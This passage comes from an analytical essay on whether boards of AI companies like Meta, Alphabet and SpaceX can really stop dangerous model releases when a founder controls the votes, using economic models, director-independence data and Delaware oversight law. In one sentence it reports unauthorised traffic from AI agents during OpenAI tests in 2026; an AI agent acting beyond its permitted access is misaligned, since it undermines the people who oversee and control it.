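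Even if the appendix is binding, the word "may" means that a board that never reverses a decision still complies with it. The legal risk would fall on managers, for instance if they refused to give the committee a report or released a model after the board had stopped it. A precise framework creates more of this risk than a vague one, so SB 53 gives companies some reason to be vague. xAI's paragraph on governance, for example, is so vague that the company could probably violate it only by having no governance at all.

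Finally, the value of a board's written right depends on who can delete it. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designated person then decides under the standard decision-making process. Management could therefore remove the board's right to reverse its decisions, and the board would have to use that same right, or its ordinary legal powers, to restore it. This is a practical concern because the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August could strengthen the clause, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

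At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updating the framework, under the Chief AI Officer's supervision. xAI reserves the right to change its approach as it learns more, and doesn't specify who would approve a change. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company removed its board's right to reverse decisions, the public would find out, but possibly not until a month later.

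A board could protect the right from management by putting it in a committee's charter. Directors adopt those charters, and a chief executive has no authority as an officer to rewrite them.

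## What a reversal right is worth when a founder can replace the board

A board can have the right to stop a release and still have little say over which models come out. Economists call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduced the terms and models how one party can have formal authority while another has real authority. The model applies to a board and its managers, among others.

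### Formal, real and borrowed authority

In the model, an agent looks for projects and recommends one to a principal, who can always overrule the agent. Investigating projects takes effort. The principal picks the project she prefers if she has investigated, but otherwise accepts the agent's proposal because she might choose something worse on her own. In that case, the agent has real authority even though the principal keeps the right to overrule.

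Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her and the agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests agree. The agent finds a project to propose with probability *e*. A principal who knows nothing can expect *eαB*, and one who knows everything gets *B*, so the gain from finding out is

(1 − *eα*)*B*.

Directors therefore have less reason to check the work of managers who are well prepared and seem to share their aims. Aghion and Tirole also show that principals rubber-stamp more when they are overloaded or in a hurry. Principals investigate less the sooner a product will be obsolete, so directors may be less thorough in reviewing AI models that a rival could overtake within months.

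These problems affect any board. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, no one can replace the principal for overruling the agent. If someone can, and her decision stands only with probability *s*, her gain from finding out falls to *s*(1 − *eα*)*B*. When *s* drops from 0.9 to 0.2, directors lose 78% of the benefit of investigating.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that nobody can truly give away a decision right inside a firm, because the boss can always overturn what a subordinate decides. The subordinate keeps the right only while the boss gains more from respecting the arrangement than from breaking it.

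Company policy gives Meta's Chief AI Officer the power to approve releases, and the people above that officer can take the power back. A safety committee set up by the full board is in a similar position, because the board could dissolve it. The board itself is different. Its authority comes from statute, so even with 82% of SpaceX's votes, Musk cannot release a model by voting his shares.

A controller who cannot overturn a board's decision can still replace the directors who made it, and directors have few ways to stop this. Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, had a bylaw that required more than a simple majority to remove directors. Delaware's Court of Chancery struck it down in 2017, holding that the state's code gives that power to a majority, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier*. Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes, so a valid two-thirds rule would have prevented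 him from removing directors on his own.

Directors can't remove each other either, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. If Meta's board dismissed Zuckerberg as chief executive, he would still be a director.

### Four conditions for a successful reversal

For a board to stop a dangerous release, the directors must learn of the danger in time, disagree with management about it, and act. Then their reversal must stand. The chance of success is the product of the four probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened. With invented figures, a company without a controller might have

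0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288,

and a company whose controller wants the release might have

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0144.

The board stops about 29% of dangerous releases in the company without a controlling founder and 1.4% in the company with one, a twentyfold difference. Three of the four probabilities are lower when a founder has control. The founder chooses the directors and will probably pick people who share the founder's judgement, so they disagree less often. Directors who do disagree may keep quiet to save their seats, and the founder can replace those who act.

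The chance of learning about the danger is held equal in both cases because control has two opposite effects on it, and it's hard to know which is larger. Directors who expect to lose have less reason to investigate, but a chief executive who expects to win has less reason to hide anything. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent whose interests differ enough from the principal's withholds information that would help her overrule him. He has no such motive if she cannot overrule him, so Zuckerberg could tell Meta's directors more than Pichai tells Alphabet's without risking being overruled.

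The last column of the table shows the result for the company with a controller when one probability at a time is raised to its level in the other company.

| Condition | No controller | Controller | Overall chance if only this condition improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board learns in time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.44% (no change) |
| It disagrees with management | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.4% |
| It acts | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.84% |
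| Its reversal stands | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.48% |

Protecting the reversal helps most, and it probably helps more than the table shows, because directors who expected their decision to last would also be more willing to make it. If both of the last two probabilities rose to their levels without a controller, the board would stop 17.3% of dangerous releases, twelve times as many as before.

Better reporting would help much less. If management had to tell the directors about every planned release, so that they always learned of a danger in time, the company without a controller would stop 36% of dangerous releases instead of 28.8%. The company with a controller would stop 1.8% instead of 1.44%.

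More favorable assumptions about the founder-controlled board narrow the gap but don't close it. If the last three probabilities for that board were all 0.5, it would stop 10% of dangerous releases, about a third as many as the board without a controlling founder.

Ratings of safety frameworks can miss this difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and gave OpenAI 90% for board-level oversight, quoting its reversal clause. Naver, a South Korean internet company whose framework gives final decisions to its board or risk management committee, also got 90%. Nine of the twelve got 10% or less. If Meta copied OpenAI's clause and set up a matching committee, it would presumably score about the same, even if the clause was worth a twentieth as much there.

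### Reverse or yield, accept or replace

Whether a reversal stands depends on the controller. In a simple game with two moves, the board first either reverses the release or leaves it in place. If the board reverses it, the controller then either accepts the decision or replaces enough directors to undo it.

Let *V* be what the release is worth to the controller, after subtracting any worry about the model's dangers. Let *R* be what replacing the directors costs the controller in legal fees, bad publicity, a lower share price and employees who quit. Replacing them takes *t* weeks, and each week of delay destroys a fraction *d* of the release's value. The controller accepts the reversal if

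*R* + *dtV* > *V*,

in other words, if replacing the board costs more, delay included, than the release is worth.

Suppose *R* is $300 million. A controller who can replace the directors instantly accepts reversals of releases worth less than $300 million and undoes the rest. If replacement takes eight weeks and each week costs 5% of the release's value, the release loses 40% of its value and the threshold rises to $500 million. For a release worth $2 billion, the controller would accept the reversal only if replacement took more than 17 weeks.

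The right therefore constrains a founder least on the releases the founder values most. This is a serious weakness for AI safety, because those releases are likely to be the company's most capable models, which tend to carry the worst risks.

A controller's small stake in the company can make this worse. Zuckerberg has about 14% of the economic interest in Meta, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. He would bear that fraction of shareholders' losses if he dismissed the board and receive the same fraction of their gains from the release, so his small stake doesn't by itself favour either choice. But he gets the full value of any personal, non-financial benefit from the release. Meta's vision includes developing "personal superintelligence", according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026). If he wants to build it for its own sake,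 that wish counts in full towards *V*, while other shareholders' losses don't count towards *R*.

Two things could make a controller more willing to accept a reversal. A formal reversal may persuade the controller that the model is dangerous, which reduces *V*. The controller may also want customers, regulators and recruits to believe that the board has real power, and firing the directors would destroy that belief. This second reason raises *R* and is the kind of self-enforcing arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe. But if the release were valuable enough, the controller would still accept that damage and fire the directors.

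The directors act first, so they have to guess how the controller will respond. If they know *V* and *R*, they will reverse a release only when the controller would accept the reversal, unless they think it is worth being publicly dismissed for. A controller who knows what the directors know will avoid proposing a release they could successfully reverse. Outsiders therefore see reversals and dismissals mostly when one side has misjudged the other.

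### One disputed release at four companies

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in ten days. Safety staff warn the directors that it could help amateurs carry out major cyberattacks, but the chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough. The directors vote to delay the release by three months, and the chief executive decides to fight them.

At a company with dispersed shareholders, a chief executive who wants to replace the board has to persuade the holders of a majority of the votes, most of whom have never heard of the model. Delaware companies can leave up to thirteen months between annual meetings, according to *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), an article on the state's rules for removing directors. The three months will probably be over before shareholders get a vote, and the board can dismiss the chief executive in the meantime. The chief executive's best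 hope is to convince the directors that they have misread the tests. That may well work if the chief executive knows far more about the model than they do, so formal authority alone doesn't guarantee that the board will prevail, even at a company like this.

At Meta, Zuckerberg could respond to the vote by electing directors who would approve the release. If the charter allows written consent, the model might still come out on the planned date.

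But Zuckerberg may not care about every release. Meta's framework leaves approval to his subordinates, and if he has no strong view, the directors can overrule those subordinates without provoking anyone with the votes to retaliate. A reversal right at Meta would therefore be most useful for models Zuckerberg has taken little interest in.

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk and four others were due to hold the Class B seats on the company's eight-member board after the share sale. If everyone attends and Musk votes to release a model, five of the other seven directors must vote against the release to block it.

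Musk needs five votes on the board to undo their decision. He has his own, and he can replace the other four Class B directors by written consent without replacing the remaining three directors. The three-month hold might therefore last an afternoon, or a few days if the directors had used the bylaws to delay him.

Alphabet's chief executive cannot do any of this, so the outcome depends on Page and Brin. If they side with Pichai, they would have to remove directors at a meeting, because Alphabet's shareholders may not act by written consent, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025. The Delaware Code requires at least ten days' notice of a meeting, so the planned release date would probably pass before the meeting.

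Alphabet's remaining directors can fill any seats left empty by a removal. If only Page, Brin and Pichai of the ten directors favoured the release, the founders would have to remove five of the other seven. That would give the three supporters a three-to-two majority, enough to choose the new directors. The founders would get the release, but more slowly and with more publicity than Musk would.

If Page and Brin disagreed with each other, the reversal would probably stand, since neither has enough votes alone.

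The third possibility is that both founders support the board against Pichai. Their 52.7% then protects the directors. At a company with dispersed shareholders, a determined chief executive could look for investors to help vote the board out, but at Alphabet no group of investors could outvote the founders. The directors would also be more willing to act with both founders beside them in the boardroom. If the chance that they act is 0.9 and the chance that the reversal stands is 0.99, the invented example becomes

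0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.356.

This is better than the 0.288 at the company without a controller, so voting control can strengthen a board's right to reverse a decision. Suppose Alphabet's founders supported the board in a fraction *f* of disputes, the 1.44% figure applied to the rest, and the directors knew in advance whether the founders would support them. Alphabet's board would then do better than the board without a controller only if *f* was above 0.8. The true threshold may be lower, because Alphabet's directors have more time than the 1.44% figure assumes and the founders may disagree with each other.

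Founders who can use their votes to protect a cautious board can also use them to push a board to be less cautious. If Pichai held back a model that Page and Brin wanted to release, they could back directors who ordered him to release it.

### Delay, alarm and reputation

A reversal that the controller later undoes still has some value if the delay prevents some harm, although it is counted as a complete failure in the analysis so far. A delay of weeks might give the company time to add safeguards, or software makers time to fix the flaws that the model can exploit.

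In the invented example with a controller, the board acts against 7.2% of dangerous releases (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3). The controller overrides it in four-fifths of those cases, or 5.76% of dangerous releases, which leaves lasting stops in 1.44%. If a delay prevents a quarter as much harm as a lasting stop, the overridden reversals are worth another 1.44%. This doubles the value of the right to 2.88%, which is still only a tenth of its value without a controller.

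A quarter is probably too generous for a delay of hours. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that during OpenAI's tests in 2026, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May but didn't understand how much it mattered until an audit in July. If it takes two months to understand a warning, the day or so SpaceX's directors could gain would hardly help, though the several weeks that might be available at Alphabet could be useful.

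Dismissing a board also attracts attention, because American securities rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement, the company must describe it, but if a controlling shareholder removed the director without cause, the company only has to report the removal and its date. Directors who want the public to know about a dangerous model would therefore do better to resign before they can be removed, and to put their reasons in writing.

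The alarm could bring in regulators, alert customers and lead employees to refuse to work on the release. It works best as a threat, because a controller who expects public anger may decide that the release isn't worth it, while anger after the release may come too late to undo it.

A controller who loses a dispute in March can avoid most of the alarm by waiting for the next annual meeting, when a few departures look normal, and leaving the opposing directors off the list of candidates. This is too slow to save an urgent release, so the current reversal stands. But it weakens the next one, because the new directors will know why there were vacancies.

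Directors' reputations are a less reliable protection. A director who approved a model that later caused a disaster would be remembered for it, and some directors would rather lose their seat than take that risk. But a director known for defying founders could lose other opportunities, especially if they invest in start-ups and want founders to accept their money.

### Deterrent or empty right

If a board has never reversed a release, its right to do so may be working perfectly well, or the directors may never dare to use it. When the right works, managers who expect a reversal will fix the model or drop it before the directors have to vote. Aghion and Tirole suggest another innocent explanation. A sensible superior may build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, so that subordinates keep showing initiative.

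Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested that power. They also don't treat the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops could come from alert supervisors or from poor work earlier in the process. They give more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge.

Their comparison with banking supports this. Bank supervisors start with questions and warnings, which they use about a thousand times as often as their strongest power, so a supervisor who has never closed a bank may still be effective. But Switzerland's financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, though never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. For an AI company's board, the equivalent of a warning is a request for more tests or a delay, such as the two requests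 OpenAI's safety committee made.

Voting control makes the usual tests less informative. A board could hold a drill by ordering a pause on a minor model and checking that staff obeyed. This would show that the company can stop a model and that managers follow instructions. It would show almost nothing about the controller, who would accept a reversal that cheap anyway. The same is true of real reversals of unimportant products. Evidence about a founder has to come from decisions that the founder cared about:

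- The founder had publicly committed to a release, the board delayed or changed it, and the founder left the directors in place.
- Records made before the decision show that management weakened or postponed an important release because a director objected.
- The directors received the safety evidence while the decision was still open, including evidence against the founder's preferred choice.
- Directors who had opposed the founder on something important were candidates again at the next annual election.

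Most of this evidence is in company records that outsiders rarely see, and a director's objection may never become public. If it does, outsiders can check the last item themselves, because the companies publish the candidates' names before each election.

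## How independent the three boards are and what they have done about AI risk

Eleven of Meta's twelve directors and seven of Alphabet's ten count as independent under stock-exchange rules. Those rules mostly cover directors' ties to the company, with little on their ties to its founder.

### Independent of the company or of the founder

Nasdaq's Listing Rule 5605 bars some directors from counting as independent, including anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years and anyone it has paid more than $120,000 in a year for something other than board service. An executive of another business also doesn't count as independent if payments between the two companies exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. For everyone else, the board has to decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement.

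The 5% limit leaves room for very large payments. Meta's 2026 proxy statement records about $2.3 billion paid to the chip company Broadcom in 2025, while Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was a Meta director. Broadcom's revenue that year was about $64 billion, so the payments came to only 3.6% of it. Meta's board found Tan independent. (He left the board in May 2026.)

Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* that independent directors are poorly placed to protect other shareholders from a controller, because the controller decides whether directors join the board and stay on it. Bebchuk and Hamdani propose making some directors accountable to the public shareholders by letting those shareholders elect them, or at least veto their election and removal. These directors would have a special role in decisions where the controller's interests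 conflict with those of other shareholders, but not in ordinary business decisions.

As it stands, the proposal would therefore do little for AI safety. It was designed for decisions like a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, where Musk has a large interest in both companies. Releasing a dangerous model might be profitable for Musk and the other shareholders alike, so it would usually count as ordinary business.

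Da Lin (2019) argues in *Beyond Beholden* that controllers can reward directors as well as remove them. A director who cooperates may later get another board seat or a job from the controller, so even one who doesn't mind losing the current seat has a reason to agree. Meta has hired a former director. Dina Powell McCormick joined the board in 2025, left it the same year, and became the company's president and vice chairman in 2026. Her years at Goldman Sachs and in government could explain the appointment, so it doesn't show that Meta rewarded her for loyalty.

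But controllers also have reasons to want candid directors. Zuckerberg loses more money than anyone else if Meta makes an expensive mistake, and directors who flatter him won't help him avoid one. Several of his directors run large companies, so losing the board seat would do them little harm. Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, passes the other directors' views on to Zuckerberg, and the independent directors evaluate his performance as chief executive.

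This is a good reply about advice, because a founder who is unsure about a model's risks may well listen to a director he respects. It is much weaker once he has made up his mind, because he can want to hear objections without wanting to be bound by them.

### Meta's directors

Meta's independent directors have served for about five years on average, and five of the eleven joined in 2024 or 2025. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has been on the board since 2008.

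When the board judged its members' independence, it considered business ties for eight of the eleven. Six have senior positions at companies that buy advertising from Meta: Peggy Alford (eBay), Patrick Collison (Stripe), John Elkann (the carmaker Stellantis), Andrew Houston (Dropbox), Dana White (the Ultimate Fighting Championship) and Tony Xu (DoorDash). Meta also pays Stripe, Dropbox and the Ultimate Fighting Championship for services. In 2025 it bought WaveForms AI, a start-up in which Andreessen's firm had a stake. Kimmitt's law firm does legal work for Meta, though he takes no part in it.

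Most of these ties are weak evidence of dependence. Almost every large consumer business advertises on Facebook or Instagram, and DoorDash would presumably continue to if Xu left the board. Andreessen has more to lose, because a venture capitalist benefits when a company like Meta buys start-ups he has backed.

Alford's tie is to Zuckerberg himself. Until February 2019, she was chief financial officer and head of operations at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan. She joined Meta's board that May, according to Meta's *Leadership and Governance*. Nasdaq's rule on past employment covers jobs at the company, so her job at the initiative doesn't count, and it ended more than seven years ago. But Alford now chairs the committee with sole authority to recommend board candidates, which means a former employee of Zuckerberg leads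 the search for directors who would oversee him.

If all the Class B votes at Meta's 2026 meeting went to Alford, about 44% of the other votes were withheld from her. Shareholders don't have to give reasons, and those who withheld their votes may have been objecting to the company's voting structure rather than to her.

Three of Meta's directors, Collison, Houston and Xu, run companies they founded. Meta's proxy statement lists Collison's insight into the "dynamics of a founder-led company" among his qualifications. Such directors may understand Zuckerberg's problems unusually well, but they may also be slower than most to think a board should overrule a founder.

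### Alphabet's directors

Alphabet's seven independent directors have served for about fifteen years on average, three times as long as Meta's. Ram Shriram joined in 1998 and John Doerr in 1999, when Google was a small private company. John Hennessy, the chair, joined in 2004.

Alphabet's board found Doerr independent even though he chairs Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm with financial ties to Alphabet. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Alphabet's investment arms put about $42 million into companies that Kleiner Perkins funds had also backed, according to Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement. Kleiner Perkins funds also invested about $120 million in Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car business.

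Many of the directors also know each other through Stanford University, where Page and Brin studied. Hennessy, its former president, holds a post there named after Shriram's family. Doerr and another director, the chemist Frances Arnold, advise the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability. Shriram and Robin Washington, a senior executive at the software company Salesforce, have positions at Stanford Health Care.

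None of this disqualifies a director under the listing rules. Decades of shared history could make it awkward to oppose Page and Brin, but could also make opposing them easier. Hennessy was a university president before Google went public and doesn't need the founders' help with his career. A director who has known them for 22 years might be able to tell them they are wrong without damaging the relationship.

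Outside shareholders seem less willing to support long-serving directors. Hennessy won 85% of all votes in 2026, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that he won only about 54% when Class B votes are excluded. On the same basis, it estimates that R. Martin Chávez, a former Goldman Sachs executive who joined the board in 2022, won 97%.

Alphabet's board includes Hennessy, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Arnold, a Nobel laureate who uses AI to design enzymes. At Meta, the technology investor Charles Songhurst is the only outside director whose listed qualifications include AI. But none of the 22 directors' biographies in the two companies' proxy statements lists work on AI safety. OpenAI's board includes Christiano, who has spent much of his career on AI safety.

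Alphabet's board and its committees can hire outside advisers at the company's expense without management's consent. They could use this power to have independent researchers check a model's safety tests before its release.

### SpaceX's directors

Musk can fill every seat on SpaceX's board, so even a director with no business tie to the company needs his support to stay.

Long business relationships can add to that dependence. Antonio Gracias, an investor who has served on the boards of SpaceX and Tesla, made a large fortune by backing Musk's companies. In its 2024 ruling on Musk's pay at Tesla, Delaware's Court of Chancery treated that fortune and the two men's friendship as reasons to doubt Gracias's independence from Musk. Nasdaq's numerical limits cover payments from a company, not gains on its shares or friendship with its founder.

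SpaceX has been a listed company only since June, so unlike Meta and Alphabet, it does not have a full year of committee meetings or director elections to judge it by.

### The committees that cover AI

Meta and Alphabet reorganised their board committees in 2025. In June, Meta created a Risk & Strategy Committee and merged most of the work of its audit and risk committee and its privacy and product compliance committee into a single Audit & Privacy Committee. In October, Alphabet instead divided its audit committee's work, moving most compliance work to a new Risk and Compliance Committee.

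| Committee | Members | Part in AI oversight | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Audit & Privacy | Nancy Killefer (chair), Peggy Alford, John Arnold | Product compliance, including generative AI | 5, from June |
| Meta, Risk & Strategy | Charles Songhurst (chair), Marc Andreessen, John Arnold, Dana White | Weighing growth plans, including technology, against risks | 2, from June |
| Alphabet, Audit | Roger Ferguson (chair), R. Martin Chávez, Robin Washington | Reliability and capacity of infrastructure | 13 |
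| Alphabet, Risk and Compliance | Roger Ferguson (chair), R. Martin Chávez, Robin Washington | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI "as needed" | 1, from October |

Meta's three-person Audit & Privacy Committee oversees generative AI on top of the accounts, internal audit, tax, cybersecurity, young users' well-being, European competition rules and a privacy programme that the Federal Trade Commission requires. Its AI work is described as compliance, the same narrow term that Meta's safety framework uses for the board's role. The Risk & Strategy Committee can take a broader view, but it makes recommendations to the full board.

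Alphabet's new committee can request information from management and investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to the company's records, facilities and employees. It therefore has the power to be informed and the power to review, the first two of the five powers a board can have over a safety decision. The proxy statement does not list a power to approve or stop a release among the committee's main responsibilities.

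The committee existed for less than three months of 2025, so its single meeting that year is weak evidence of how active it will be. Its overlap in membership with the Audit Committee is a better reason for doubt. Alphabet has given compliance its own agenda without adding a director, and the three directors who handle it were already meeting thirteen times a year as the Audit Committee.

Alphabet says that the full board, which met eight times in 2025, also discusses AI strategy regularly and at length. As directors, Page and Brin would hear any concern raised there. Committee meetings are open to all directors, but the independent directors also meet without management or the founders and could discuss concerns privately then.

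### A committee that shareholders sued for

A lawsuit settlement, the *Stipulation* (2025), required Alphabet's board to create the Risk and Compliance Committee and take certain compliance duties away from the existing audit committee. In the derivative suit, shareholders sued Alphabet's directors and officers on the company's behalf over Google's alleged monopolies.

The dates are consistent with the committee having resulted from the settlement. The two sides agreed the main terms on 13 March 2025 and filed the settlement on 30 May. The court gave final approval on 30 September, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, and the board set up the committee in October.

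At a hearing that July, Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told the judge that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that he did not believe the company would have agreed to it otherwise. He also called it a bigger fight than the money, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025).

Hennessy's letter to shareholders in the 2026 proxy statement presents the committee as a reflection of the board's "commitment to robust oversight." That isn't false, since the board did approve the settlement, but the letter doesn't mention the lawsuit that led to the committee.

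In their proposal on AI oversight, shareholders criticize changes Alphabet made to its committee charters in October 2025, so they wrote it after the committee existed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* therefore cannot be right in suggesting that the proposal led the company to create the committee before the vote.

The shareholders alleged that Alphabet's board had heard repeated warnings and ignored them because insiders controlled it. In June 2025 the judge, Rita Lin (2025), questioned in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* how the remedy, a committee designed to bring warnings to the board, would address that problem. The shareholders' lawyers replied in their *Response to June 18 Court Order (ECF No. 90) Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that more oversight would help the board engage with future warnings.

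That answer doesn't really meet the objection, and Lin seemed to accept that. She told the lawyers at the hearing that she saw real value in the committee but found it hard to imagine any reform that would tackle insider control directly. The same limit applies to AI, because better information does little to change how directors act if they defer to the founders.

The settlement also includes at least $500 million in compliance spending over up to ten years. This may not be new money. Alphabet said in its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that it didn't track all such spending centrally, and Feldman later put the cost of one central compliance programme at $78 million in 2024. He added that much of the $500 million could go towards complying with European AI regulation. Those rules may or may not cover the risks that worry safety researchers most.

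The committee is hard to abolish for now. Most of the settlement's terms last at least four years after final approval, until autumn 2029 or later. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that the court keeps the power to enforce them.

### The votes on AI oversight

The proposal that Alphabet's shareholders voted on in June 2026 came from the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and other investors. They wanted the Audit Committee's charter to include formal oversight of AI, especially its risks to the human rights of users and others. They argued that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025, just as it was spending far more on AI. The board replied that the full board already oversaw AI, and that broad charters let committees respond as new risks arose.

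The proposal got 3.73% of the votes, and at most about 11.5% of those outside Class B.

At Meta, a proposal for an annual report on AI data did better. According to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc*, it asked the company to assess the risks of using unethically or illegally obtained data in its AI systems. Meta reported 504 million votes in favour and 4.45 billion against, which is 10.1% support counting abstentions. Excluding Class B shares, support was at most 32.6%. A proposal on the same subject at Alphabet received 12.2% support, or an estimated 37.6% excluding Class B shares.

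These proposals would therefore have failed even without the founders' votes. Outside shareholders were about three times as likely to vote for a report on data as for writing AI oversight into a charter. They may have thought the new Risk and Compliance Committee was enough, or disliked telling a board how to divide its work. None of the twenty shareholder proposals at the two companies asked to give the board the right to stop a release, so nobody knows how much support such a proposal would get.

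The results cast doubt on whether Bebchuk and Hamdani's kind of director, one answerable to outside shareholders, would improve AI safety. Such directors would be freer to oppose a founder, but they may not use that freedom to delay a profitable model if those shareholders care more about data and voting rights than about who oversees AI.

### Two safety failures

Two recent episodes show how much more the public can learn about founders' decisions than about directors'.

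In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what its chatbots could say. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over harm to children, filed internal company messages in court that became public in January 2026. In one from March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls on Meta's chatbots and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively, and said the documents also showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep sexually explicit chatbots away from younger users.

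The messages are second-hand evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, but they suggest that the question reached him. They don't show whether it reached the board. The board had a committee for privacy and product compliance at the time, and young people's safety on Meta's products was already a major legal risk, so directors had good reason to ask about chatbots for teenagers, but whether they did is unknown. In his letter in the 2026 proxy statement, Kimmitt says that the board oversaw management's work on youth health and well-being during 2025, but he doesn't mention chatbots or describe any decision the directors changed.

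In May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal for Meta to study linking executives' pay to child safety. It got 3.4% of the votes, and at most 11% of the votes from shares other than Class B.

The second episode concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users got Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, into sexualised images. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users. Five days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. CNN reported, citing an unnamed source, that a few weeks before the scandal Musk had complained to xAI's staff about limits on its image generator.

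SpaceX's directors were not responsible for xAI in January, because SpaceX didn't buy it until 2 February. By then the images were international news, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations, so the directors very likely knew. They could have asked for stronger safeguards as part of the purchase, or ordered them afterwards. The governance section of the safety framework that xAI put into effect in June doesn't mention SpaceX's board, which suggests that the directors didn't insist on a formal role. They may still have pressed Musk in private.

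In both cases, the missing evidence would be in board papers, which would show what management sent the directors, when, and what the directors asked for in reply. In the Alphabet suit, the shareholders' lawyers obtained records of the board's deliberations on competition and used them to negotiate the settlement. The directors denied wrongdoing and the case settled, so the court never decided whether they had ignored the warnings.

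## Whether legal duties and lawsuits constrain a controlling founder

Alphabet's shareholders could sue because directors owe duties to the company, whoever elected them. A defender of founder control could argue that Meta's directors therefore have a legal reason to stop a dangerous release, and that Zuckerberg has a legal reason to let them. Directors he picked owe Meta as much loyalty as directors picked by outside investors would, he owes some duties of his own as controller, and shareholders can ask a court to enforce both.

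Delaware law sets these duties at Meta and Alphabet, and Texas law sets them at SpaceX.

### What directors have to do about a known danger

Delaware judges presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, called the business judgment rule, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational. Delaware companies can also exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones do. A shareholder who wants directors to pay for a disaster therefore normally has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

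Directors can act in bad faith by doing nothing to oversee the company. The Court of Chancery set out this duty of oversight in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Under later rulings, a shareholder must show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. The judge who decided *Caremark* considered this one of the hardest claims in company law to win.

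Delaware's Supreme Court made the claim somewhat easier in 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report food safety problems to it, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. Blue Bell argued that its managers had complied with food regulations. The court held that this didn't show that the directors themselves had tried to oversee food safety, which they had to do because it was so central to an ice cream company.

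Dangerous AI models could meet the same test. Meta's directors might argue that severe AI risks are less central to Meta than listeria is to Blue Bell, since Meta earns most of its money from advertising. That argument would be awkward to make because Meta's stated vision includes building superintelligence.

Blue Bell's directors were unusually inactive, however. Meta and Alphabet both have committees that cover AI, and having a committee that meets, receives reports and keeps minutes is usually enough to defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system, even if the committee doesn't make any model safer.

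The remaining basis for a lawsuit is that directors ignored warnings. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let Boeing's shareholders sue over the 737 Max, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The court treated the first crash as a warning that the directors had failed to act on. A safety team's written objection before a release might also count as a warning if it reached the board.

Oversight claims also work best when the company has broken a law. Shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds after Russian hackers used the company's software to reach its customers. The same court dismissed the suit in 2022, partly because the shareholders couldn't point to a law the company had broken. A company whose model helps amateurs carry out cyberattacks may not have broken one either. California's SB 53 narrows this gap because a developer can now break the law by violating its own published framework.

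Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must first ask the board to bring the case or show that at least half the directors couldn't judge that request impartially. Delaware's Supreme Court dismissed a suit against Zuckerberg at this stage in 2021 because most of Facebook's directors were independent enough to decide. A controller's power to remove directors doesn't by itself prove that they depend on him, but closer ties can. In *Marchand*, the court doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell, even though he had once voted to reduce the chief executive's power.

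### Whom the duties protect

Directors must promote the company's long-term value, within the law, for the benefit of its shareholders. Harm to other people matters to this duty mainly when it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers for the company.

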